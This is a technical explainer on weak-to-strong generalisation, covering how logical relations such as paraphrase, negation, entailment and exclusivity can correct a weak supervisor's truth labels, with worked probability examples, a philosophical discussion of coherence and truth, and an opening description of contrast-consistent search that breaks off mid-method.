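# Using logical relations between statements to correct truth labels

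## Weak labels, neighbourhoods and expansion

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable source and ends up more accurate than those labels. The source, called the weak supervisor, may be a person, a simple rule or a smaller model. It labels statements as true or false (or reviews as favourable or unfavourable, or images as healthy or diseased), and some of these weak labels are wrong. The stronger model, called the student, is trained to reproduce the labels, so it may reproduce the mistakes too. Pseudolabel correction occurs when the student corrects enough of these mistakes to become more accurate than its own training labels.

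Much of the interest in the effect comes from a worry that people may soon have to judge AI systems' work on questions they cannot reliably answer themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated that situation with two language models. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used it to label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 fine-tuned on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the accuracy gap between that smaller model and GPT-4 fine-tuned on true labels. The figure rose to nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's confident predictions even where they contradicted the labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to real oversight, the larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the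 gap.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to elicit that representation. This makes it plausible that a student will correct some of the mistakes in its labels, but it doesn't explain which ones it will correct and which it will copy. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an explanation based on each mislabelled example's neighbours. If many of them are correctly labelled, it is hard for the student to copy the mistake without getting the neighbours wrong too. The result depends on what counts as a neighbour, which is usually a text with similar wording or a similar internal representation. Statements can also be logical neighbours, when the truth of one constrains the truth of another, but it is far from obvious whether such neighbours would spread correct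 labels or would just as easily lead to a consistent set of false ones.

### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The theory starts with a neighbourhood function, which gives every example x a set N(x) of related examples. The neighbourhoods can be chosen freely as long as the relation is symmetric, meaning that if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. For example, N(x) might contain every text within a certain distance of x in some model's representation, or every fluent paraphrase of x.

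A classifier is robust at x if it gives the same label to x and to all of x's neighbours. Few real classifiers are robust at every point, so Lang and colleagues also prove their results for classifiers that are robust on average, meaning that most examples get the same label as most of their neighbours. These results require a stricter count of neighbours, which ignores neighbourhoods connected by only a few links.

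Expansion is a property of the data and the weak labels together. Take all the examples that share one true label, say all the negative film reviews that the supervisor has labelled. Split them into the good set, where the weak label is correct, and the bad set, where it is wrong. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U of the good set,

P(N(U) | bad) > c · P(U | good) whenever P(U | good) > q.

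So any sufficiently large part of the good set must have a proportionate part of the bad set among its neighbours. With c = 0.8, half of the good set must reach more than 40% of the bad set. A c close to zero means that few correctly labelled examples lie near the supervisor's mistakes. The theorem needs the condition only for subsets that some possible student would label both correctly and robustly, which helps because checking every subset of a large dataset is computationally infeasible.

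### How the bound can fall below the supervisor's error rate

Theorem 4.1, the result on pseudolabel correction, puts a ceiling on the student's error within such a group of examples. Write α for the supervisor's error rate in the group (below one half), d for the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, r for the share at which the student is not robust, and e for the student's error against the truth. Then

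e ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αr/(1 − 2α).

- The disagreement d is what training tries to reduce.
- The term α(1 − 3c/2) is the charge for the supervisor's mistakes. Without any expansion it is simply α, and the ceiling is then the trivial one: the student might inherit every mistake and add a new one at each disagreement. Expansion lowers the charge, and once c passes two thirds the charge becomes a credit.
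- The term 2αr/(1 − 2α) is a penalty for fragility. It vanishes for a student that is robust everywhere and grows steeply as the supervisor approaches coin-flipping.

The factor 3/2 comes from counting errors and disagreements, which is easiest to follow with two labels and a fully robust student. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 10 of 100 negative reviews. The student corrects 8 of those and makes 2 new mistakes elsewhere, so it disagrees with the weak labels on 10 reviews and is wrong on 4. In general, e = d + α − 2k, where k is the share of examples on which the student corrects the supervisor. In this example, e = 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.16 = 0.04. We subtract k twice because each correction removes one of the supervisor's errors and also accounts for a disagreement that would otherwise be a new error by the student.

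Expansion gives a lower bound on k. The theorem covers only students whose disagreements and non-robust examples together make up at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the group. A robust student that meets this condition is right on at least three quarters of the good set. If q is small enough for a set of that size to expand, the neighbours of those examples include at least 3c/4 of the bad set. The student gives neighbours the same label, and all examples in the group have the same true label, so the student is also right on that part of the bad set. Hence k is at least 3cα/4. Subtracting twice that amount from d + α leaves d + α(1 − 3c/2).

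For a fully robust student, the ceiling on its error is below the supervisor's error rate exactly when d < 3cα/2. For this to hold, the student has to follow the weak labels closely, but it can disagree with them somewhat, and more so when expansion is greater.

When expansion holds, a student that copies every weak label does not meet the theorem's condition. It gives one label to a mislabelled example and the other to its correctly labelled neighbours, so it is not robust at any of them. Expansion then rules out robustness on most of the good set. The copy is therefore not a counterexample, even though its d is zero and the formula would seem to give it fewer errors than the supervisor whose labels it repeats. On this account, correction needs a student that cannot fit the mistakes without fitting the surrounding examples less well.

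### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a deliberately crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labels a review positive (1) if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative (0) if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it gives no label, and it covers only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its content.

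Lang and colleagues used paraphrases as neighbours. One negative review complains that watching the film was "an incredible burden", and the rule labels it positive because it contains "incredible". A paraphrasing model first restated the review without "incredible" or "horrible", and GPT-4 then rewrote it to include "a horrible burden". The rule labels this version correctly, so the pair links a mistake to a correctly labelled neighbour. To estimate c, they trained the student five times on random subsets of the data and kept the smallest expansion they found.

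| True label | Supervisor's error (α) | Measured expansion (c) | Student's disagreement with weak labels (d) | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative) | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 (positive) | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the bound is below the supervisor's error, and the student did correct the supervisor. For positive reviews, expansion is weaker, the bound is above the supervisor's error, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. These comparisons use the student's worst errors from the five runs. On average, the student correctly labelled about 95.5% of the covered negative reviews, against 89.5% for the rule, and about 69.1% of the covered positive ones, against 67.1%. The positive figure varied by nearly five points between runs, so it shows no clear change.

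The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the theorem. The simpler formula gives about 0.09 for negative reviews, still under 0.11, and again 0.37 for positive ones. Both calculations omit the penalty for non-robust examples, which Lang and colleagues left out because they wanted to show that expansion exists. The search for the worst-expanding set was also heuristic, and a more thorough search could only have lowered c. The bounds are therefore estimates, not guarantees, and two classes of film review are a small sample. Still, the theory distinguished the class where correction happened from the one where it did not.

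Lang and colleagues also trained a second student on the same weak labels, and its results show the role of representation. This student is a classifier that uses only word counts, so it treats "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" as having nothing important in common. It can fit the rule perfectly by using two words and ignoring all others, and its accuracy on the covered reviews was identical to the rule's, at 89.5% and 67.1%.

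### What later work added

The 2024 theorem describes when correction happens but not how to bring it about. Later that year, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, attributed expansion to overlapping examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the weak supervisor can use and a hard pattern that only the student can use. The supervisor labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The student can then correct the supervisor's labels on examples that contain only the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues derived an expansion bound for this case and ran experiments on 19 language datasets, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of eight billion. In general, the student's advantage grew with the share of overlapping examples. When there were too few of them,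 or the method for finding them was too unreliable, the student did worse than its supervisor.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the bound beyond text, to outlining cell nuclei in images of brain tissue, with neighbours defined by image features. The bound on the student's error was 0.32 and the actual error was 0.17, so the bound held but was loose, at nearly twice the true value. The student's error was also lower than that of its automatic labels.

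Other papers use neighbours to correct or select labels before training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) estimates which questions the strong model can answer alone and, for the rest, replaces each weak label with one aggregated from nearby examples in a graph of embeddings. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) argue in *DC-W2S* that existing theory is mostly post hoc and gives little help in selecting data. They study labels for individual steps of biological reasoning, and rate each label by whether several automatic labellers agree on the step and whether they agree on the steps around it. Their version of expansion gives every label a probability of being correct instead of dividing labels sharply into good and bad sets.

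Weak labels can also be filtered without using neighbours. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct, then discards the doubtful ones. Averaged over five multiple-choice benchmarks, a supervisor with 52.6% accuracy produced a student with 87.1%, compared with 87.0% for the same student trained on true labels. Unfiltered weak labels already gave 86.0%. However, the filter has to learn from true labels on a related benchmark, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed. The effect of a supervisor's errors can therefore be reduced when related true labels are available. Without such labels the problem is harder, and the relations among the statements are one of the few resources left.

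### Why similar wording is a poor guide to truth

When Chan and colleagues built neighbourhoods from text similarity alone, they found reasoning steps that sounded alike but concerned unrelated biology, so they restricted the candidates to steps about similar genes. The problem is worse for statements of fact. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" differ in one word, but only the first is true.

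If a neighbourhood function links these two statements, a student that labels both correctly counts as non-robust, and a student that is robust across the link must be wrong about one of them. This problem was largely absent from the film reviews, partly because paraphrasing usually preserves sentiment and partly because Lang and colleagues used a classifier trained on true labels to reject any paraphrase whose sentiment had changed. That filter is reasonable in an experiment meant to measure expansion, but it can't be used when the true labels are missing.

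Measurements of text similarity support this worry. The standard method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares two lists by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a check of this kind meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. An order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and an order to administer it to them scored 0.96. The check missed all 56 of the meaning-breaking edits in the test, and no other threshold would have helped much. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. In Frias's material, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports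 a pair of nearly identical sentences about research grants whose similarity rose from 0.96 to 0.98 after one of them was negated.

Embeddings still carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer to the original 79 to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each condition, but the result suggests that embeddings of ordinary text reflect meaning, though much less than they reflect wording. One could therefore train an embedding to respond to the claim rather than the phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) does this for answers to questions, using wrong answers to the same question as the contrast because they share its topic and often its sentence structure. The resulting embedding measures equivalence,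 so it groups answers that make the same claim, even if that claim is false.

Neighbourhoods made of equivalent statements would not mix true statements with false ones, but they would expand poorly. The film-review rule erred because of a particular word, so a paraphrase without that word could be labelled correctly. But a supervisor who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mislabel every paraphrase of that statement. Almost none of the statement's neighbours will then have correct labels, so c is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect correction.

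Similarity also misses useful links. By Lagrange's theorem in algebra, the size of a finite group is a multiple of the size of each of its subgroups. It follows, after several steps and a few facts about prime numbers, that dividing 2¹⁰⁰ by 101 leaves a remainder of 1. Someone unsure of the theorem can check the remainder with a pocket calculator, and a different remainder would show that something in the chain was false. But the two statements have almost no vocabulary in common, so no measure of wording would link them.

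Even an embedding that tracks facts closely is poorly suited to representing entailment, which can hold in only one direction. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the reverse does not hold. The shorter sentence omits the shirt, so a measure of factual sameness scores the pair lower, even though the longer sentence guarantees the truth of the shorter one. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained an embedding model to treat two texts as close only if they state the same facts. On a standard set of sentence pairs, a classifier using the embeddings then became less accurate at telling entailment from contradiction, falling from 87% to 70%.

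The alternative is to define neighbours by logic. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) does something close to this for arguments, measuring their similarity by the premises they share, up to logical equivalence, and by the overlap in what follows from their conclusions. For truth labels, a logical neighbourhood would consist of statements whose truth values constrain one another. A statement's neighbours would include its negation, its consequences and rival answers to the same question, and the theorem would need to be adapted to links that require opposite labels or hold in only one direction. The statements naming Canberra and Sydney as the capital would still be neighbours, but the link between them would now forbid labelling both true. Such a link can also help correct a label based on a false belief where a paraphrase cannot, since a supervisor who is wrong about the capital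 may have correctly labelled some other statement that the belief rules out. One can establish the link without knowing which of the statements is true.

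## Five statements about Australia's capital: what logical relations fix and what they leave open

Suppose a weak supervisor labels each of these statements true or false:

1. Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. Australia's capital city is Canberra.
3. Canberra is not the capital of Australia.
4. Sydney is the capital of Australia.
5. The capital of Australia is on the coast.

Statements 1 and 2 are true. The other three are false, since Canberra is the capital and lies well inland. A supervisor who believes that Sydney is the capital could label all five incorrectly without the labels contradicting each other.

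### Counting the consistent labellings

There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label five statements true or false. A labelling is consistent if it breaks none of the stated relations, so each relation rules out some of the 32.

| Relation added | What it rules out | Consistent labellings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32 |
| Paraphrase: 2 restates 1 | Different labels for 1 and 2 | 16 |
| Negation: 3 denies 1 | The same label for 1 and 3 | 8 |
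| Exclusivity: the two cities are not both the capital | 1 and 4 both true | 6 |
| Entailment: 4 implies 5 | 4 true and 5 false | 5 |
| Entailment: 1 implies that 5 is false | 1 and 5 both true | 4 |
| Exhaustiveness: the capital is one of the two cities | 1 and 4 both false | 2 |

Paraphrase and negation each halve the number of ways to label the statements, because the label of one statement determines the label of the other. The remaining relations are weaker because each rules out only one of the four ways to label a pair.

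The four labellings left before the last step correspond to four places the capital could be: Canberra, Sydney, another coastal city such as Perth, or another inland town such as Alice Springs. Exhaustiveness, the assumption that the capital is either Canberra or Sydney, rules out the last two. This assumption isn't a law of logic, though it would hold automatically in a multiple-choice question with two options. The entailments also depend on geography, since Sydney is on the coast and Canberra is not. Someone can know all this without knowing which city is the capital.

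The two surviving labellings are the truth (true, true, false, false, false) and the complete misconception (false, false, true, true, true), which differ on every statement. Further relations of this kind can't rule out either one. If we can establish a relation without knowing which of the two cities is the capital, it must hold in either case, so it permits both labellings.

Such a group of statements can be represented as a signed graph, a set of points joined by links marked "same" or "opposite". Frank Harary studied these graphs in the 1950s, and he and the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright used them to model friendship and enmity. Harary proved that a consistent labelling exists exactly when every closed loop has an even number of "opposite" links. Equivalently, the points divide into two camps, with "same" links inside each camp and "opposite" links between them. Here one camp contains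 statements 1 and 2 and the other contains statements 3, 4 and 5, but the graph doesn't show which camp is true.

A component made only of such links therefore has either two consistent labellings or none. If a thousand separate components have two each, those labellings can be combined in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways.

In the example, exclusivity and entailment combine to fix whether two statements have the same label or opposite labels, though neither relation does this alone. Exactly one of the two cities is the capital, so statements 1 and 4 have opposite labels. If the capital is on the coast, it isn't Canberra, so it must be Sydney; and if it is Sydney, it is on the coast. Statements 4 and 5 must therefore have the same label.

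### Adapting the theorem to negations

The theorem on pseudolabel correction treats true and false statements as separate groups and counts only neighbours within a group. A statement and its negation are never in the same group, so negation links add nothing to the expansion c. They also make correct labels count as a failure of robustness, because a student that labels statement 1 true and statement 3 false has given different labels to two neighbours.

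The following repair is an original derivation and not a result of Lang and colleagues. It tracks whether the student is in error at each statement, instead of which label the student gives. Write E(x) = 0 if the student is right about statement x, and E(x) = 1 if it is wrong. Suppose a correct paraphrase or negation link joins x to x′, and the student obeys it. Then

E(x) = E(x′).

A student that gives a statement and its paraphrase the same label is either right about both or wrong about both. The same is true when the student gives a statement and its negation opposite labels, because their true labels are also opposite.

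This equality replaces one step of the original proof. That step starts from a statement x that the supervisor mislabelled and a neighbour x′ that both the supervisor and the student label correctly. The step is then f(x) = f(x′) = y(x′) = y(x), where f is the student's label and y the true one. The first equality holds because the student is robust, the second because it labels x′ correctly, and the third because x and x′ have the same true label. The first and third equalities fail across a negation link. The new step, E(x) = E(x′) = 0, requires only that the student's labels for x and x′ are consistent with the link and that its label for x′ is correct.

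The rest of the proof is counting, and it carries over:

- The disagreement d keeps its value. With only two labels available, the student disagrees with the supervisor exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong.
- The share r is now the proportion of statements at which the student breaks a link.
- True and false statements form a single group, because the correct error status is 0 for all of them. The group has one supervisor error rate α and one expansion c.

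With these meanings, and under the same conditions as before, the bound on the student's error holds unchanged.

Pooling true and false statements can help when a supervisor accepts claims too readily. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 10% of true statements and 60% of false ones. The original theorem doesn't cover the false statements alone, because it requires an error rate below one half. If there are equally many true and false statements, the pooled error rate is 35%, and negation links can carry correct labels from the true statements to the false ones.

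Observing E requires knowing the truth, but E appears only in the proof. A student's labels show whether it obeys the links. Measuring c is harder because it requires true labels, and Lang and colleagues measured it only over paraphrases of film reviews.

### Relations that work in one direction

A student can obey an entailment and still label only one of the two statements correctly. Labeling statement 4 false and statement 5 true is consistent with 4 entailing 5, because a false premise can have a true conclusion. But the student is then wrong about the coast (statement 5), even though it is right about Sydney (statement 4).

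Labeling one statement in an entailment correctly guarantees a correct label for the other in two cases. If the premise is true and the student labels it true, the student must also label the conclusion true. If the conclusion is false and the student labels it false, the student must also label the premise false. Statement 5 is false, so a student that labels the statement about the coast correctly must also label the one about Sydney correctly, but the reverse does not hold. When the premise is false and the conclusion is true, a correct label for either one does not guarantee a correct label for the other.

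When two statements are mutually exclusive, a correct label on one guarantees a correct label on the other only if the first statement is true. A student that accepts Canberra must reject Sydney, but one that rejects Sydney can still be wrong about Canberra. If both statements are false, as with Sydney and Melbourne, correctly rejecting one doesn't guarantee a correct label on the other. A student that wrongly accepts Sydney, however, must correctly reject Melbourne.

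The derivation can extend to one-way relations. For a student that obeys its links, the proof only moves from a statement with a correct label to one the supervisor mislabelled, so a one-way relation could count as a link in whichever direction it passes on correctness. The neighbourhoods would no longer be symmetric, and the direction would depend on truth values that nobody knows in advance. One could still enforce the relation, but it would be hard to predict how much it would help.

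Using all six relations solves the problem for the capital example. Together they determine whether any two of the five statements have the same label or opposite labels, and the adapted theorem covers the whole group.

### How much the nearest consistent labelling corrects

Lang and colleagues suggest looking for a student that fits the weak labels as well as it can while staying as robust as possible across neighbourhoods. A simple, idealised version considers only fully consistent labellings and chooses the one that changes the fewest weak labels. In the capital example, the two consistent labellings disagree on all five statements, so this method chooses the one that matches at least three of the five weak labels.

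Suppose first that the supervisor mislabels each statement with probability 20%, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when three or more of the five labels are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The chosen labelling is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so 5.8% is also the expected error per statement.

Fewer relations correct fewer errors. With only the paraphrase and negation links, a majority vote can correct the labels of statements 1 to 3, but statements 4 and 5 keep their weak labels, and the average error is 14%. Adding exclusivity and the two entailments lowers it to 11% if ties are broken at random, and adding exhaustiveness lowers it to 5.8%. A single negation pair corrects nothing on average. When its two labels conflict, one must be wrong, but identifying it requires other information. Each consistent labelling gets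 one vote, and choosing between them at random leaves the error at 20%.

Larger groups strengthen the effect. With 25 statements related in the same way and independent errors, a 20% error rate falls to about 0.04%. But if the supervisor is wrong more than half the time, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the vote increases the error. A 60% error rate rises to 68% with five statements and to about 85% with 25.

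Whether the supervisor's errors are independent matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the supervisor labels every statement correctly in 80% of such groups and every statement incorrectly in the other 20%, as might happen if the labels in each group all depended on one belief. The error rate is still 20%, but the labels in every group are already consistent, so the nearest consistent labelling is the one the supervisor gave, and no errors are corrected.

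An intermediate case is probably more realistic. If 10% of the groups are entirely wrong and independent mistakes in the other groups bring the total error to 20%, those other groups have an error rate of one in nine. The vote reduces that rate to about 1.2%, so the overall error falls to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.012, or about 11%. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the groups that were entirely wrong.

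| Errors in the weak labels | Error before | Error after | Expansion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| Independent | 60% | 68% | Theorem does not apply |
| One group in five entirely wrong, no other errors | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| One group in ten entirely wrong, independent errors elsewhere | 20% | 11% | 0.47 |

The values of c are for one student, which always picks the nearest consistent labelling. In the first row, this student is right about 97% of the statements that the supervisor labelled correctly, and the neighbours of those statements include 82% of the supervisor's mistakes, so c is 82/97, or 0.84. With this value, the simple form of the bound puts the error at no more than 13%, and the tighter form gives exactly 5.8%. The exact figure is not a successful prediction, because calculating c required the true labels.

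If the student could give any labels that obey the links, c would be much lower. About a third of the groups contain no mistakes, and a student that was right only about those groups would correct nothing.

When some groups are labelled entirely wrong and the rest entirely right, c is zero for every possible student, because no correctly labelled statement has a wrongly labelled neighbour. The bound then reduces to the trivial inequality e ≤ d + α. A student that copies every weak label satisfies every link in this case, and its error is exactly α.

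An observer cannot use the links to find these groups either. In the first row of the table, about two thirds of the groups contain a conflict, so an observer can tell that there are many mistakes even without true labels. In the third row no group contains a conflict, just as if the supervisor had been right about everything. Conflicts can therefore help estimate the number of independent mistakes, but shared mistakes produce no conflicts.

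Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. Lang and colleagues criticise earlier theories for treating a weak supervisor's errors as random noise. They point out that when the supervisor is a rule or a smaller model, no separate random process corrupts the labels, and certain examples get the wrong label every time. This does not prove that errors within a logical group are shared, but a supervisor that answers all five questions from one belief about the capital will get all five wrong if that belief is wrong.

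### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have debated a very similar problem about beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by fitting together with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two traditional objections. A system of beliefs might be coherent while having no contact with reality, and other, equally coherent systems may contradict it. The two labellings of the capital group are rival systems of this kind. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) makes the related point that a well-written novel is usually untrue but may be more coherent than reality.

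Agreement seems to be evidence in some circumstances. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are many false stories each could have told, so they are unlikely to agree unless the story is true. Lewis thought this worked only if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with. In 1985, Laurence BonJour disagreed, arguing that independence was enough.

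On the usual definitions, Lewis was right. Michael Huemer gave a first proof in 1997 and Olsson a more general one in 2002. Let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The reports are independent if, given that A is true or given that it is false, neither affects the probability of the other. A report has no credibility if it leaves the probability of A unchanged, so that P(A | E₁) = P(A). This can happen only if the witness is equally likely to make the report whether A is true or false. If neither report has credibility, the same holds for the pair, because independence makes the probability of both reports in each case the product of their separate probabilities. Hence P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), which means the agreement does not make A more probable.

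The corresponding supervisor is wrong exactly half the time, and the nearest consistent labelling is then also wrong half the time, however large the group of statements. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time and a statement is as likely to be true as false, two independent labels that agree are right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the second label just repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%.

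Some philosophers reject the definitions behind the proof. Huemer later proposed weaker versions of both conditions and showed that agreement can then support a claim, though not that it must. Poston argued in 2021 that BonJour's view fails only because of the probabilistic framework. These replies have less force for truth labels, because a supervisor's error rate is a frequency, which probability theory describes well.

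Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection in 1994, that a more coherent set of claims can be less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. One source reports that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety cannot fly. These two reports fit together poorly. A third source reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims fit together well, but they are less likely to all be true than the first two alone, because each added claim is another chance to be wrong.

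Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this comparison leaves out the evidence. The third claim came with a third report, and the three claims given three reports can be more probable than the two claims given two. Likewise, adding the statement about the coast to the group helps if the supervisor judges it separately. If someone derives its label from the supervisor's label for Sydney, the group gets larger without any new evidence.

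Coherence is an imperfect guide to truth, even when sources are independent and credible. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann write that coherence raises our confidence in information from independent and partially reliable sources, other things being equal. But in 2003 they also proved that no numerical measure of coherence always ranks the more probable set of claims higher. They constructed two sets of three claims whose order of probability reverses when the reliability of the sources changes. Any measure that doesn't account for reliability must therefore rank the two sets wrongly at some level of reliability. For the same reason, the most coherent group of labels isn't necessarily the most accurate.

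The results rule out a guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable, but it may still tend to be. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere, 2008) tests coherence measures as rules of thumb, and in its computer simulations almost all the established measures gave the higher score to the more probable set in most cases. None of this affects the simpler use of coherence to detect errors. If a set of labels breaks a correct logical relation, at least one of the labels is wrong.

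Two coherence theories are close to being methods for correcting labels. Nicholas Rescher starts with claims that may contradict one another, finds the consistent subsets to which no other claim can be added without contradiction, and selects the most plausible of these subsets. Paul Thagard divides claims into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible on which pairs should be accepted or rejected together and which should be separated.

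Thagard's basic theory handles only constraints between pairs of statements, but some inconsistencies arise only when three statements are combined. For example, any two of the claims "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cara" and "Cara is older than Ann" could be true together, but not all three. Thagard reports ways to convert such cases into pairwise constraints. The theory also gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, so it does not rely on coherence alone.

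### Anchors

An anchor serves as such an observation. It is a statement whose label one trusts for reasons independent of the consistency constraints. In a component with two consistent labellings, anchoring any one statement is enough to choose between them. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital might still remember from a visit that the national parliament is far from the sea. They can then reject statement 5 and follow the links to correct the other four labels.

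If a component allows more than two labellings, the choice of anchor affects how many remain. Without exhaustiveness, the capital group has four labellings. Learning that statement 1 is true leaves one, learning that the capital is not on the coast leaves two (one for Canberra and one for some other inland town), and learning that it isn't Sydney leaves three.

Anchors need to be reliable, because a wrong anchor makes every label in a two-labelling component wrong. Suppose anchors are correct 90% of the time and always overrule the vote. The error is then 10%, whatever the weak labels were. When one group in five is entirely wrong, anchors would cut the error from 20% to 10%. But when errors are independent, they would raise it from the 5.8% that the vote achieves alone. Overruling the vote makes sense only when the anchor is more likely to be correct than the vote.

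Each component needs one anchor, so a thousand separate groups of five statements need a thousand anchors, or one trusted label for every five statements. Joining two components with a correct "same" or "opposite" link reduces the number of anchors needed by one.

A few anchors can also test for shared mistakes. If 20% of groups are entirely wrong, checking one statement in each of 20 randomly chosen groups would miss the problem only about 1% of the time. The check would also give a rough idea of how common shared mistakes are, but it would correct only the groups it sampled.

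### Faulty links

Every link so far has been correct, but in practice a person or a program has to identify the relations, and some will be mistaken. For example, a program might decide that "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales" and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" cannot both be true. Since both are true, every labelling consistent with that link would contain an error.

Such errors accumulate with distance. Suppose each link has a 10% chance of being wrong, "same" where it should be "opposite" or the reverse. An anchor at one end of a five-link chain gives the correct label at the other end if the number of wrong links is even, because two reversals cancel. The probability of this is (1 + 0.8⁵)/2, or about 66%. After 20 links it is barely above 50%, so the anchor is almost useless.

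Loops can reveal some faulty links. By Harary's theorem, a loop with an odd number of "opposite" links has no consistent labelling, so at least one of its links must be faulty. The loop doesn't show which one, and two faults in the same loop can cancel out and go undetected. Checking whether a whole graph is consistent is easy, but finding the smallest set of links to remove from an inconsistent graph is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works for every graph.

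Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction*, worked out how accurately one can recover true labels when both the labels and the links contain errors. In their model, each link is wrong with probability p and each label with probability q, all independently. Their method first ignores the labels and finds an assignment that satisfies as many links as possible. Reversing every label in that assignment satisfies the same links, so the method then chooses between the two by a majority vote of the noisy labels.

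The outcome depends on the shape of the graph. In a long chain, most pairs of points have at least one faulty link between them. If the labels carry almost no information, every method gets a large share of the points wrong.

A square grid is much better, because most points have four neighbours. Three correct links override a single faulty one, and a point becomes ambiguous only when two are faulty, so the error is proportional to p² rather than p. For link error rates up to 1.7%, Globerson and colleagues show that on a large grid the better of the two opposite assignments is wrong at no more than about 8p² of the points, or 0.08% when 1% of links are faulty. In a simulated grid of 400 points with 40% of the labels wrong, the method was nearly as accurate as the best possible one when few links were faulty.

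The proof is based on the case where the chosen assignment is wrong throughout some region and right just outside it. At least half of the links across the region's border must then be faulty, because otherwise reversing all the labels inside would satisfy more links. Large mistakes are therefore unlikely when every large region has many links to the outside. Mathematicians also call this property expansion, but it depends only on how the points are linked, whereas the expansion in Lang and colleagues' theorem depends on which points the supervisor labelled correctly.

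Noisy labels can also make accurate recovery possible on chains. Foster, Reichman and Sridharan (2017), in *Inference in Sparse Graphs with Pairwise Measurements and Side Information*, consider graphs without loops, including chains, in which the links are more reliable than the labels. Among the assignments that break at most about twice the expected number of faulty links, their method picks the one closest to the noisy labels. If no links are faulty, this is essentially the nearest consistent labelling. The share of wrong labels in the result is at most roughly proportional to p, apart from logarithmic factors, even on a long chain. The guarantee weakens as the noisy labels approach random guesses.

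The labels help here because their errors are scattered. If a faulty link would reverse the rest of the chain, most of the labels beyond it conflict with the reversal, so the method can break the link. Both papers assume that label errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the points. If a false belief has instead reversed every label in a component, the correct links fit those labels perfectly, so the method finds no inconsistency to correct.

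## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth with negation pairs alone

Enforcing consistency doesn't change a group of weak labels that all stem from the same false belief. Another approach uses no weak labels and looks for a signal of truth in the stronger model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. These may reflect whether the text is true even when the model's output is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for this signal using a single logical relation, negation, and no true/false labels in training.

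### How the method works

CCS starts from a set of yes/no questions and a language model whose weights stay fixed.

1. **Build contrast pairs.** Write each question q twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No" form such a pair, and exactly one of the two is true.
2. **Take activations.** Run each text through the model and record the activations at its last word, usually from the final layer.
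3. **Subtract each group's mean.** The most obvious difference within a pair is the final word. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺, and the average "No" activation from every x⁻, removes the average effect of that word.
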